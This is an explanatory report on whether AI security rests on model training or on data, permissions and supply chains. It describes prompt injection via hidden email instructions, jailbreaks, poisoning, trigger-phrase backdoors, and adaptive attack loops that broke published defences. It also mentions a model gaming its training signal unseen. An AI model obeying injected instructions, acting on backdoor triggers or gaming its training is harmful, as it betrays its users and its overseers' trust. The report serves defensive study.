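# Is AI security a matter of safer models, or of data, configuration and supply chains?

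## What is the model layer, and what is in dispute?

AI security is the work of keeping attackers from misusing AI systems, misleading them or stealing through them. Most of these systems now run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next words in a passage, which lets them answer questions, summarise contracts and draft emails. The companies that build these models, called *developers*, try to make them safe in two main ways. *Safety training* teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions it should not follow. *Red-teaming* means attacking one's own model or system to find its weaknesses. Many security researchers argue that the security of an organisation that puts a model to work, called a *deployer*, depends less on these measures than on the data the model takes in, the permissions it holds and the outside components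 it relies on.

### An assistant that reads the inbox

A company of a few hundred people might install an assistant for its office staff that reads the company's inbox, searches its files and can send email. The design is ordinary, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes a similar reference architecture for businesses in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In that architecture, a language model draws on documents, databases and web pages, and passes its output to applications that, among other things, generate email.

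Someone in accounts asks the assistant what a supplier's contract says about late payment and tells it to answer the supplier's email. Ordinary software around the model combines the request, the email, passages from the files and standing instructions (the *system prompt*) into one text. The model takes that text as input and generates more text, including a draft reply and a request to use a tool, in this case "send email". The software carries out the request with whatever permissions the assistant's account has. A model connected to tools like this is called an *agent*.

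The *model layer* consists of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training), the learned filters around the model, and the training meant to make both behave safely. The *system layer* is everything else in the deployment.

| Part | In the inbox assistant | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web text, books and code; perhaps the company's own old emails | System layer until training, model layer afterwards |
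| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Model layer |
| Learned filters | A smaller model that screens requests and replies | Model layer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions such as "never send files outside the company" | System layer |
| Retrieved documents | The emails and files that a search brings in | System layer |
| Tools | Reading mail, searching files, sending mail | System layer |
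| Permissions | Which folders the account may open and whom it may write to | System layer |
| Packages | Other people's code that connects the model to the mail server | System layer |
| Hosting | Cloud servers, accounts and network | System layer |

The system prompt is hard to place in this table because it is a setting that the deployer can change in a minute, but it works only if the model follows it. A rule such as "never send files outside the company" holds in the system prompt only as long as the model complies, whereas a mail server would enforce the same rule whatever text the model produced. NIST accordingly lists system prompts together with safety training among the restrictions that an attacker may try to bypass. Filters also need to be classified with care, since a fixed rule that blocks certain addresses involves no machine learning and belongs to the system layer.

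### Six ways for it to go wrong

A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, an employee asks a model to write a convincing fake notice from the company's bank. The model refuses, so he rewords the request until it complies.

In a *prompt injection*, the user is the victim. Suppose a stranger sends a company an email with a hidden line of text telling its AI assistant to find the newest contracts and email them to an outside address. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's emails, the assistant reads the hidden line along with everything else and sends the contracts. Microsoft has had to patch a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites this flaw, EchoLeak, through which a specially written email could expose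 sensitive data without a click from the user. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection to distinguish it from the direct kind, which the user types in. Here, "prompt injection" alone means the indirect kind.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier. Suppose the company trains its copy of the model further on five years of its own correspondence, and a bookkeeper has slipped a batch of messages into the archive in which one supplier's invoices always pass without question. The tuned assistant learns to pass that supplier's invoices too. The term also covers material planted in the reference files the assistant searches, such as a false payment policy with the wrong bank details.

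A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a company might download a model that passes every test and works well for months, until an email containing an odd phrase triggers it to attach a confidential file to its reply. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the weights directly.

If an assistant sends its mail through a package that a stranger maintains, an automatic update can make the package copy every message to that stranger. This is a *supply-chain compromise*. There was a similar case in September 2025. Postmark, an email-delivery company, warned that an impostor had published a connector for AI agents under its name, built up trust over 15 versions, and used the next one to start secretly copying users' emails to an outside server. According to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was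 quietly sending emails to a third-party*, the change took one line of code, in a package downloaded about 1,500 times a week. Postmark called the addition a backdoor, in the older sense of hidden code in a program. Safety training could not have removed that line, because it changes a model's weights and the line was in the package.

*Misconfiguration* can cause a leak without an attacker. An administrator might give the assistant's account access to every folder, including personnel files, and an employee who asks about pay bands then gets her colleagues' salaries. Some system-layer leaks have other causes. From 21 January 2026, customers reported that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was drawing on emails labelled confidential, despite a policy that forbade it. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed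 Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The customers had set the policy correctly, but the software failed to apply it. Anyone who counts incidents by cause has to decide how to classify such a case.

### Where the line between the layers breaks down

Poisoning is even harder to assign to one layer, because it enters through the system layer and ends up in the model layer. The bookkeeper's messages were originally files in an archive, and a check on who could write to the archive would have stopped them. Training turned them into a slight shift in a great many weights, which tightening access to the archive cannot undo.

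Official and industry classifications reflect this confusion. NIST classes both data poisoning and the poisoning of ready-made models as supply-chain attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber-security authority, also treats training data as part of the AI supply chain. Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) includes model weights among the supply chain's "data components", which makes the whole model layer data under its scheme. Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how one organisation can tune an existing model on poisoned data and pass it on, so that the next organisation receives altered weights as if they were any other component. The deployer can scan a package for known flaws, but Google Cloud points out that nobody can review a model by hand as they would review code, and it recommends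 recording where models and datasets came from.

Classifying poisoned models as "supply chain" cases rather than "model" cases makes the system layer appear responsible for more of the trouble. It helps to ask separately where the fault entered and where someone could still have stopped it. If a poisoned model is already in use, one option is to find the bad behaviour and train it out of the weights. Another is to restrict what the system allows, because an assistant that cannot send files outside the company cannot do so in response to a trigger phrase. NIST also recommends this second approach, treating models as untrusted components and designing applications accordingly. How well testing finds such poisoning is a question for experiment.

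### Three claims in one sentence

The simplest version of the case for the system layer is that AI security is fundamentally a data, configuration and supply-chain problem. "Fundamentally" can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

The view that AI security is a matter of data, configuration and supply chains may mean that most real harm starts in the system layer. Only a count of incidents, each traced to a cause and weighted by the damage done, can support this *frequency claim*. Surveys are a poor substitute. *Where Cloud Security Stands Today and Where AI Breaks It* (2025), a Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 2,800 security leaders and practitioners, reports that 99% of organisations had experienced at least one attack on their AI systems within a year. In it, 75% said they ran AI in production. If the two figures share a base,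 nearly a quarter of respondents reported attacks on AI systems while having none in production. Pilots and bought-in tools may explain some of that, but "attack" can mean anything from a stray probe to a theft. The survey also reports that 53% name lenient access management as a top data-security challenge, which shows what worries them but not what has cost them money.

Even a good count of incidents would need careful interpretation. EchoLeak could be classed as a failure of the model or of the surrounding software, because the model acted on text it should have treated only as content, and the software let the data out. Attackers also take the easiest route, so if permissions are loose everywhere, few will bother to fool a model, and the record will make models look safer than they are.

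The *guarantee claim* holds that only controls in the system layer can rule an outcome out, whatever the attacker tries, while training can at best make it rarer. If the mail server refuses to send to any outside address, for example, no wording in an email can get the contracts to a stranger by that route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, rests on this claim, with three conditions: the rule must express what its owner wants, the enforcing software must work correctly, and every action must pass through the check. Incident counts are barely relevant to the claim. A trained defence with a proven limit on how often it fails, even under *adaptive attacks*, which are adjusted to the particular defence, would count against it. So would repeated failures of system controls that met all three conditions. Any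 guarantee is also narrow, since the mail server's rule would not stop an assistant from giving the accounts department the wrong bank details while staying within its permissions.

Someone with a budget will care most about the *priority claim*, that the next unit of effort should go to the system layer. This claim does not follow from either of the other two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of the company's next 100 incidents would start with loose permissions and 20 with text that fools the model. If a month's work on permissions would prevent 10 of the 80, because the company has already made the easy cuts, and a month's work on a better filter would prevent 12 of the 20, the filter should come first. Real evidence for the claim would compare the incidents each measure prevents with its financial cost and the usefulness lost. The answer also depends on who is asking, since most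 deployers cannot retrain a developer's model but can change a permission the same afternoon.

Press coverage of the Palo Alto survey did not separate these claims. Channel Dive gave the 99% figure and then the report's advice that securing cloud infrastructure could prevent many of those attacks, "given how many AI workloads run in the cloud". This moves from how common the attacks are to what should be secured first, and the reason given is where the systems run, not how the attacks worked. The headline of TechCentral.ie's *AI security is fundamentally a cloud infrastructure problem, says Palo Alto Networks* (2025) makes an even stronger claim than the report, which the article quotes as saying that the attack surface "hasn't moved far".

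### Who argues what

Systems-security academics mostly argue about guarantees. The position paper calls efforts to make models more robust "insufficient on their own", though it concedes they can substantially reduce the number of successful attacks.

The British government's technical advice is similar. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025, David C, a technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix because a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He accepts that training and marking untrusted text make attacks harder, but he puts more emphasis on deterministic safeguards, which are checks outside the model that give the same answer every time. He also passes on a rule that a model processing someone's material should have its privileges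 reduced to that person's. Under this rule, the inbox assistant would lose its ability to search files and send email whenever it opened a stranger's message. That would prevent the theft of the contracts, but it would also make the assistant much less useful.

Developers do the safety training, but they are not clearly on the other side of the dispute. Google's name is on the position paper, and the same paper describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, combines a model's judgement of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox, a closed-off area that limits the damage the agent can do.

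Security vendors make the strongest claims, and their claims tend to match the products they sell. *Securing the AI Ecosystem from Data to Runtime* (Yaari and Farber, 2026), a Palo Alto Networks post promoting a tool that finds exposed data, says that "AI security is fundamentally a data security problem". Another of the company's pages, *Are Enterprises Securing the Wrong Layer of AI?*, says that businesses have spent a decade protecting data and have neglected the model, and it recommends inspecting models for hidden backdoors. The company's cloud report of December 2025 has a third emphasis.

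Writing for HiddenLayer, which sells tools that protect models, Pearcy (2025) argues in *Why Traditional Cybersecurity Won’t “Fix” AI* that input filtering and access management treat symptoms, while the underlying exposure is that "the model itself can be manipulated". He still calls the traditional controls essential. Mindgard is a red-teaming company that sells tests of whole applications, and its *AI Security is Greater than Model Testing, It's an AppSec Problem* (2025) holds that jailbreaks are often a distraction unless one knows what the application can reach. David Schwed, chief operating officer of a company that builds decentralised AI infrastructure, rejects the cloud framing in CyberScoop's *AI security’s ‘Great Wall’ problem* and places the real attack surface in supply chains, agents and people. These commercial interests don't make any of them wrong, but their opinions on what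 to prioritise are weak evidence without a comparison of what each control costs and what it prevents, which none of these pieces offers.

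## Why might training never make a model a reliable security boundary?

A security boundary has to hold against an attacker who chooses input to get past it. According to the guarantee claim, a trained model cannot do this. The argument for the claim begins with how a language model takes in text.

### One stream of tokens

Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a list of numbers, its *embedding*. When the inbox assistant answers a supplier, the system prompt, the employee's request and the supplier's email are all converted this way and reach the model as one sequence. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether the employee or the supplier typed it. The model then repeatedly computes which token is likely to come next and adds it to the sequence, with no step that checks who wrote each part of the text.

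Developers use tags to mark the system prompt, the user's words and the output of tools, and they train the model to obey some of these parts and treat others only as material to work on. But the tags are tokens too, and their effect depends on what the model has learned. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how strong that effect is. They trained small classifiers to tell from a model's internal state which tag a passage was under, using identical text under every tag so that only the tag differed. Then they put real users' messages under the tag for tool output. In all four models they studied, the classifiers still gave a probability of 76 to 88% that the text came from a user, so its style outweighed its label. The models had between 20 and 120 billion weights. It is an open question whether larger models behave the same way, and whether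 better design or training could produce a clean separation.

Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers solved it. An older website might build a command in SQL, the usual database query language, by pasting in a visitor's name. A visitor who typed SQL in the name field could then get the database to run it, which is called *SQL injection*. A *parameterised query* prevents this by sending the command with a gap in it and the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text as a value to look up and never as part of the command, so the programmer doesn't have to guess what an attacker might type.

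David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads web developers to expect an equivalent fix. A language model has no place to apply one, since it uses everything in its input to predict the next token. He prefers the comparison with a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. For example, the inbox assistant may open the contracts and a stranger may not, so the stranger writes an email that gets the assistant to open them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he believes that nobody can remove the risk, only reduce its likelihood and impact. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model.

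### How far the proofs go

Several papers from 2026 try to turn this observation into a theorem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) considers a system in which instructions and untrusted text share one token stream and the model must tell them apart by their content alone. It concludes that an attacker can always write something that the model will treat as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". The paper only sketches a proof, which is that a learned rule judges text by its content, so an attacker who controls the content can shape it to fall on the wrong side of the rule. The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a language model normally gives every possible next token some probability above zero, and a "non-zero" chance of success could be one email in two or one in a trillion.

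Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by three independent researchers, put a formula to part of the problem. Suppose an ideal observer sees one piece of the model's internal state and has to say whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

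½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how different the two kinds of state are. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the ideal observer is wrong 1% of the time. For raw embeddings some overlap is certain, because instructions and emails share words like "the" and "should". Deeper in the model, though, each token's numbers have absorbed its surroundings, including the tags, and there the paper assumes an overlap instead of proving one.

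The preprint's other argument is harder to rebut. Training covers only a finite number of examples, but one request can take endless forms, such as another language, odd characters or meaningless tokens added at the end. Good behaviour on the training examples therefore cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest. This applies to any learned defence, though it doesn't show how often an attacker will find a form that works or how long the search will take.

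*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a program that rewrites prompts before they reach the model cannot make every output safe if it also leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns similar prompts into similar rewrites. Such a program has to leave some prompts on the border between safe and unsafe unchanged. The result limits only this family of defences, and does not cover a filter that passes one prompt and blocks a nearly identical one, because that filter treats similar prompts differently.

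### A small chance, many times over

None of these theorems gives a failure rate that should worry a company. The argument from repetition starts from a rate that sounds harmless. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, a malicious email fails 99 times out of 100. The chance that 100 such emails all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With 300 emails, that chance rises to about 95%. Sending 300 emails costs almost nothing, and one success may be enough to steal the contracts.

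The formula needs every attempt to have the same chance, whatever happened before. In practice, this can fail in several ways.

If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, an attacker who sends it the same email 300 times is effectively making one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, describes a test that used the same text for all hundred attempts on each request, with the model set to answer as predictably as possible. The attempts were therefore almost identical. The paper recommends counting how many different responses a series of attempts produces before drawing conclusions from the number of attempts.

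Targets also differ in how vulnerable they are. If half of all companies run an assistant that this attack can never fool, and the other half run one it fools 2% of the time, the average success rate is still 1%. But the attacker's chance of fooling a randomly chosen company's assistant never exceeds 50%, however many times they try. The table compares this with the simple case and with a model ten times as robust. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

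| Attempts | Every target at 1% | Half at 2%, half immune | Every target at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 50% | 26% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 95% |

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models jailbreak tests by assuming that the chance of success follows a smooth distribution across harmful requests. Under this model, the share of requests that have still failed after n attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very hard to get through. If α is 0.4, a value the paper uses in simulations, making ten times as many attempts still leaves about 40% of the requests that had held so far, whereas the simple formula would leave almost none. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*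 (2025) also reports that success on any single prompt follows the simple formula, while the average over many prompts rises more slowly. A failure rate averaged over a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well repeated attempts will work against one target. Feng and colleagues also found that an attack that did worse than another on the first attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

Attackers also learn from failure, which makes them more likely to succeed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds in response to the defender's replies, and every defence that depended on the model eventually failed. The only one that held was a check in ordinary code on each response before it reached the user, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Like a model's test score, that record is statistical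 evidence. If the attacks had been independent, it would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 in 5,000. To be confident that a check in code will keep working, someone has to read the code and know what it covers.

David C points out that an attacker will probably need to refine his attack, so failed requests to use a tool may alert the defender early. If the company's mail system blocks a sender after ten suspicious messages, the attacker can't make all 300 attempts from one address.

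### The model as an untrusted component

Engineers have long built secure systems out of parts they don't trust. An operating system runs a program without assuming that it is well behaved, and controls which files it may open. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this approach to agents, arguing that the model should be treated as an untrusted component and that the system around it should enforce the rules.

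In the paper's threat model, the attacker can influence the web pages, documents and tool outputs that an agent comes across, but cannot see inside the model and has not broken into the software that enforces the rules. The attacker wants the agent to misuse its access, for instance by sending out a sensitive file. An authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can widen it. The *trusted computing base* is the set of parts that must work correctly, including the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the *reference monitor*, which checks each requested action against the policy before it runs. The paper places the model outside this base and treats it as a possible attacker of the base.

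On this view, the inbox assistant can be fooled completely without a security failure. If a stranger's email causes it to request that the contracts be sent to an outside address, security still holds as long as the reference monitor blocks the request. The same check applies whether the request results from an injected instruction, a backdoor or an honest mistake. Deception and false answers inside the model are outside the paper's scope unless they lead to a forbidden action.

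The paper gives two reasons why a model should not be the only boundary. One is that natural language leaves intentions unclear. An employee who writes "send the supplier whatever they need" may or may not mean to include the price list, and a model that decides what she is allowed to send has to guess. An explicit policy determines what she can send, whatever the model guesses. However, somebody has to write that policy, and the paper says that making sure it captures what people intend is an unsolved problem. The ambiguity now arises when the rule is written instead of when the model acts, so people can at least inspect it.

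The other reason is that model behaviour is fragile. The same input can produce different actions on different runs. More importantly, even if a developer removes this randomness, the model can still take a forbidden action when an attacker changes the input.

Bhattarai and Vu, who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory and write about AI agents in scientific research, propose a similar design but make more absolute claims. They focus on agents that, like the inbox assistant, combine untrusted inputs, access to private data and the ability to act on the outside world. For these agents, they claim that training cannot guarantee the separation of commands from data, that fixed enforcement outside the model is necessary, and that their own design is sufficient to stop unauthorised actions. The last claim does not cover harm an agent does through actions it is permitted to take. *Agent Security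 is a Systems Problem* is more cautious about what training can never do, offering only a "conjecture" that persistent attackers will always evade model-based separation of instructions and data.

Two other papers from 2026 support enforcement outside the model, for somewhat different reasons. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) objects that training is a single layer of defence with no backup when it fails. It adds that someone who games a formal rule leaves a visible violation that others can fix, whereas a model that has learned to game its training signal may do so without any visible sign. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that a rule in the system prompt cannot serve as the reference monitor because it reaches the model in the same input as the text it is supposed to control. It also warns that moving the check outside the model is not enough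 if the monitor is a second model, which would still be reading text that the agent controls.

### No proof is not no protection

Training is still useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that robust, benign models "can reduce the burden on defenses". In the table, cutting the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of emails an attacker needs for a 95% chance of at least one success from about 300 to about 3,000. That gives the company ten times as many chances to notice the attack, and many attackers will go elsewhere.

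Reductions on this scale seem possible. *SecOPD* (2026) describes a training method that gives the model feedback on each token, encouraging tokens that fit the user's task and suppressing those that appear only because of an injected instruction. The strongest adaptive attack in the study succeeded about a tenth as often against the trained model as against the best earlier defence. The paper presents this as a challenge to the view that "you cannot rely on the model to be secure". The result does challenge the view that training has reached its limit, but it doesn't refute the claim that training can't guarantee security, because a future attack could succeed more often than the strongest one tried so far.

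Bhattarai and Vu overstate their case when they say that probabilistic compliance is not compliance. Security engineers rely on probabilities all the time. An attacker could guess an encryption key on the first try, but engineers accept that risk because it is tiny and well understood. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts probabilistic bounds where they rest on the mathematical hardness assumptions of cryptography. Trained models lack a comparable bound that holds even for attacks nobody has thought of yet. If someone found one, and it were low enough, the objection to using a model as a boundary would be much weaker.

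For now, the conjecture rests mainly on past failures. The paper cites earlier research on image classifiers, in which attackers repeatedly evaded defences built into the model, and a similar pattern with language models. This is decent inductive evidence, and it should make people sceptical of any new claim to have solved prompt injection by training. But most of those defences were tested on models that took all their input through one undifferentiated channel, and some researchers are now trying to change that.

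### Building the separation into the model

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives every token two possible embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent it inside the model. A token in an instruction keeps its usual embedding. If the same token appears in data, the software rotates the embedding by 90 degrees, a fixed operation that adds no learned parameters. The system's designers decide which text counts as data (emails always do, for example), so an attacker cannot change the label by wording the text differently. The researchers trained the models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. Averaged over six models, the success rate of injected instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

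The results for one of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, show why a label is not enough. From the first layer on, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish its instruction tokens from its data tokens, so the overlap in Pant and colleagues' formula had disappeared at that layer. Yet 41% of the attacks on the second benchmark still succeeded, against 43% without the change. A model can therefore carry reliable information about where text came from and still act on the text. Safety training might have taught Llama to make better use of the label, but that would again be learned behaviour.

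A newer design changes *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A model has many attention heads, and each draws on those tokens in its own pattern. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each head a small set of gates that scale its attention to trusted and untrusted tokens. Training can set the gates so that a head that helps the model follow instructions ignores the email, while another that copies out facts still uses it. For a model with 70 billion weights, this meant training only 46,080 numbers. Three of the researchers had also worked on ASIDE, which did badly in the paper's comparison once tools were involved, completing only 10% of the tasks in one test of agents.

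The gates did much better. An automated attacker that could see only the model's responses reached a success rate of 97% against an undefended model, GPT-OSS-20B, and 85% against a version with a leading training-based defence. With the gates, its best result was 10%. That figure may overstate the defence's strength, since the attacker trained against the gated model had so few successes to learn from that an attacker trained on a different target did better. In another test, an attacker with full access to the model's weights needed about three times as much computing power to succeed half the time as it did against the undefended model. This is a useful improvement, but an attacker who can afford the extra computing power can still succeed.

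These designs fall outside the strict wording of Bhattarai and Vu's theorem, because the label comes from outside the text and the attacker cannot forge it. They still give no guarantee. Each gate's value stays strictly between 0 and 1, so it can reduce attention but never cut it off. Pant and colleagues' theorem excludes architectures that enforce the separation by construction. Such a model might process trusted and untrusted text separately and let the two meet only through tightly constrained interfaces, or it might use fixed attention rules to keep untrusted text out of the computation that controls actions. The theorem also excludes systems in which a mechanism outside the model controls actions. A complete barrier inside the model is hard to reconcile with the work people want done, because an assistant that answers a supplier's email has to let the email influence what it does.

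*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that agents often need to follow instructions they find along the way, such as software documentation, so a model that never obeyed anything marked as data would fail at many legitimate tasks. Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. A supplier's email with no instructions, only a false bank account number, could still lead the assistant to put that number into a payment request.

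## How do safety training and filters hold up against determined attackers?

Safety training and filters can make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't rule them out. Researchers usually measure this with an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker succeeds. The rate depends on the attacker as much as on the defence. A defence that stops every attack on a published list may stop very few from someone who studies the defence and keeps trying.

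### How the main defences work

Some defences change only the prompt. With *Spotlighting*, the software around the inbox assistant puts markers around the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. *Prompt Sandwiching* repeats the employee's request after the supplier's email, in case the email has drawn the model away from it. RPO uses a program to search for wording that makes a model refuse known harmful requests. A deployer can add these defences without retraining the model, but they only give it more text to read.

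In safety training, the developer collects attacks, pairs each one with the response the model should have given, and adjusts the weights until the model tends to give that response. For prompt injection, a training example might pair an email that contains a hidden instruction with a reply that ignores the instruction. The developer hopes the model will generalise from these examples to attacks it has never seen.

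A more systematic version teaches the model to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt first, then the user, then anything a tool brings in. Training uses examples in which these sources conflict and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. If the system prompt forbids sending files outside the company, the assistant should refuse an employee who asks it to, and it should not treat the same request in a supplier's email as an instruction at all. The ranking is a learned habit that can fail, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI tests whether users can override higher-priority instructions.

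Training of this kind needs many attacks, and developers increasingly generate them automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. The company then used it to find weaknesses before release. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may consist mostly of small variations on one attack.

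Filters are separate classifiers that block anything that looks like an attack in the incoming text or the reply. Two other defences test whether the incoming text is controlling the model. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the instruction presumably came from the material it was reading.

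### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

Some of the strongest evidence against these defences comes from people who work for the developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The paper was published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

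All four families of attack followed the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring the result and revising the most promising attempts.

- *Gradient* attacks calculate from the model's internals which changes of wording would help most. The researchers used this method only against RPO.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains an attacking model on its own results. It had five tries in a session to improve an attack, and 32 sessions for each target.
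- *Search* has one model write variations on earlier attempts while another scores them from 1 to 10. It could query the target up to 800 times.
- *Human red-teaming* took the form of an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The training-based defences did badly. A fixed set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and StruQ, which trains models to keep instructions and data apart. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker got the model to do a different task from the one it had been given, with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

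The paper gives more detail on the defences that deployers can add to an existing model. The table shows results on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where agents handle things like email and calendars. The fixed attack is a standard template from the benchmark.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
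|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

PIGuard resisted best with Gemini, but this attacker still succeeded about seven times in ten. The agent also completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as it did without PIGuard.

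The last column shows that 75% of the search attacks succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, a lower share than for Gemini 2.5 Pro with six of the seven add-ons. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini. Whatever OpenAI did in building that model seems to have helped more than most of the defences a deployer could have added to Gemini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini too.

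An independent group had already reached a similar result on a smaller scale. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates above 50%.

### How generous were the tests?

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew how the defence worked and had plenty of computing power. This is the usual assumption in security research, since designs tend to leak. When the search attack ran against a filter, it also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, whereas a stranger who emails a company's assistant may get no feedback at all.

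Against the MELON defence, with Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had not been told about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Keeping the design secret would have helped, but most attacks would still have succeeded.

The paper also tests whether each defence can be broken. It explicitly doesn't study how hard that is, but its query counts give a rough answer. The median successful search against Gemini took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Retraining Llama to produce MetaSecAlign raised the median from 14 queries to 37. These medians leave out failed searches, so they somewhat understate the benefit of the defences, but an attacker with an automated tool would hardly notice the difference between 14 queries and 37.

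The success rate in the human contest depends on whether one counts scenarios that somebody beat or individual attempts that worked. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed, however. With MELON protecting GPT-5 at two different settings, only 1.1% and 2.4% of submissions worked.

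The 12 results can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests had different aims. To beat StruQ, the attacker had to make a model print a chosen phrase, while on AgentDojo the attacker had to make an agent take a harmful action. The researchers also picked whichever attack they expected to work best against each defence. PIGuard's 71% and Circuit Breakers' 100% therefore don't establish which defence is stronger. The paper left out designs that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios.

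### A filter with a narrower job

None of the 12 was a large developer's full set of safeguards for its most dangerous material. Anthropic has built filters to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the original version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier screened the user's request and another screened the model's answer as it appeared. Anthropic trained both on examples that a model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The main concern was a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. According to Anthropic, participants in a public bug bounty found one. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computing required.

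Further attacks exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or they could get the model to disguise its answer so that a filter reading only the answer would not flag it. In response, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, introduced a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. To save compute, they put a *linear probe* in front of it, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of conversations on to the larger classifier, and the decision is then based on both.

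Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack each version by sending it queries. Anthropic counted an attack as "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

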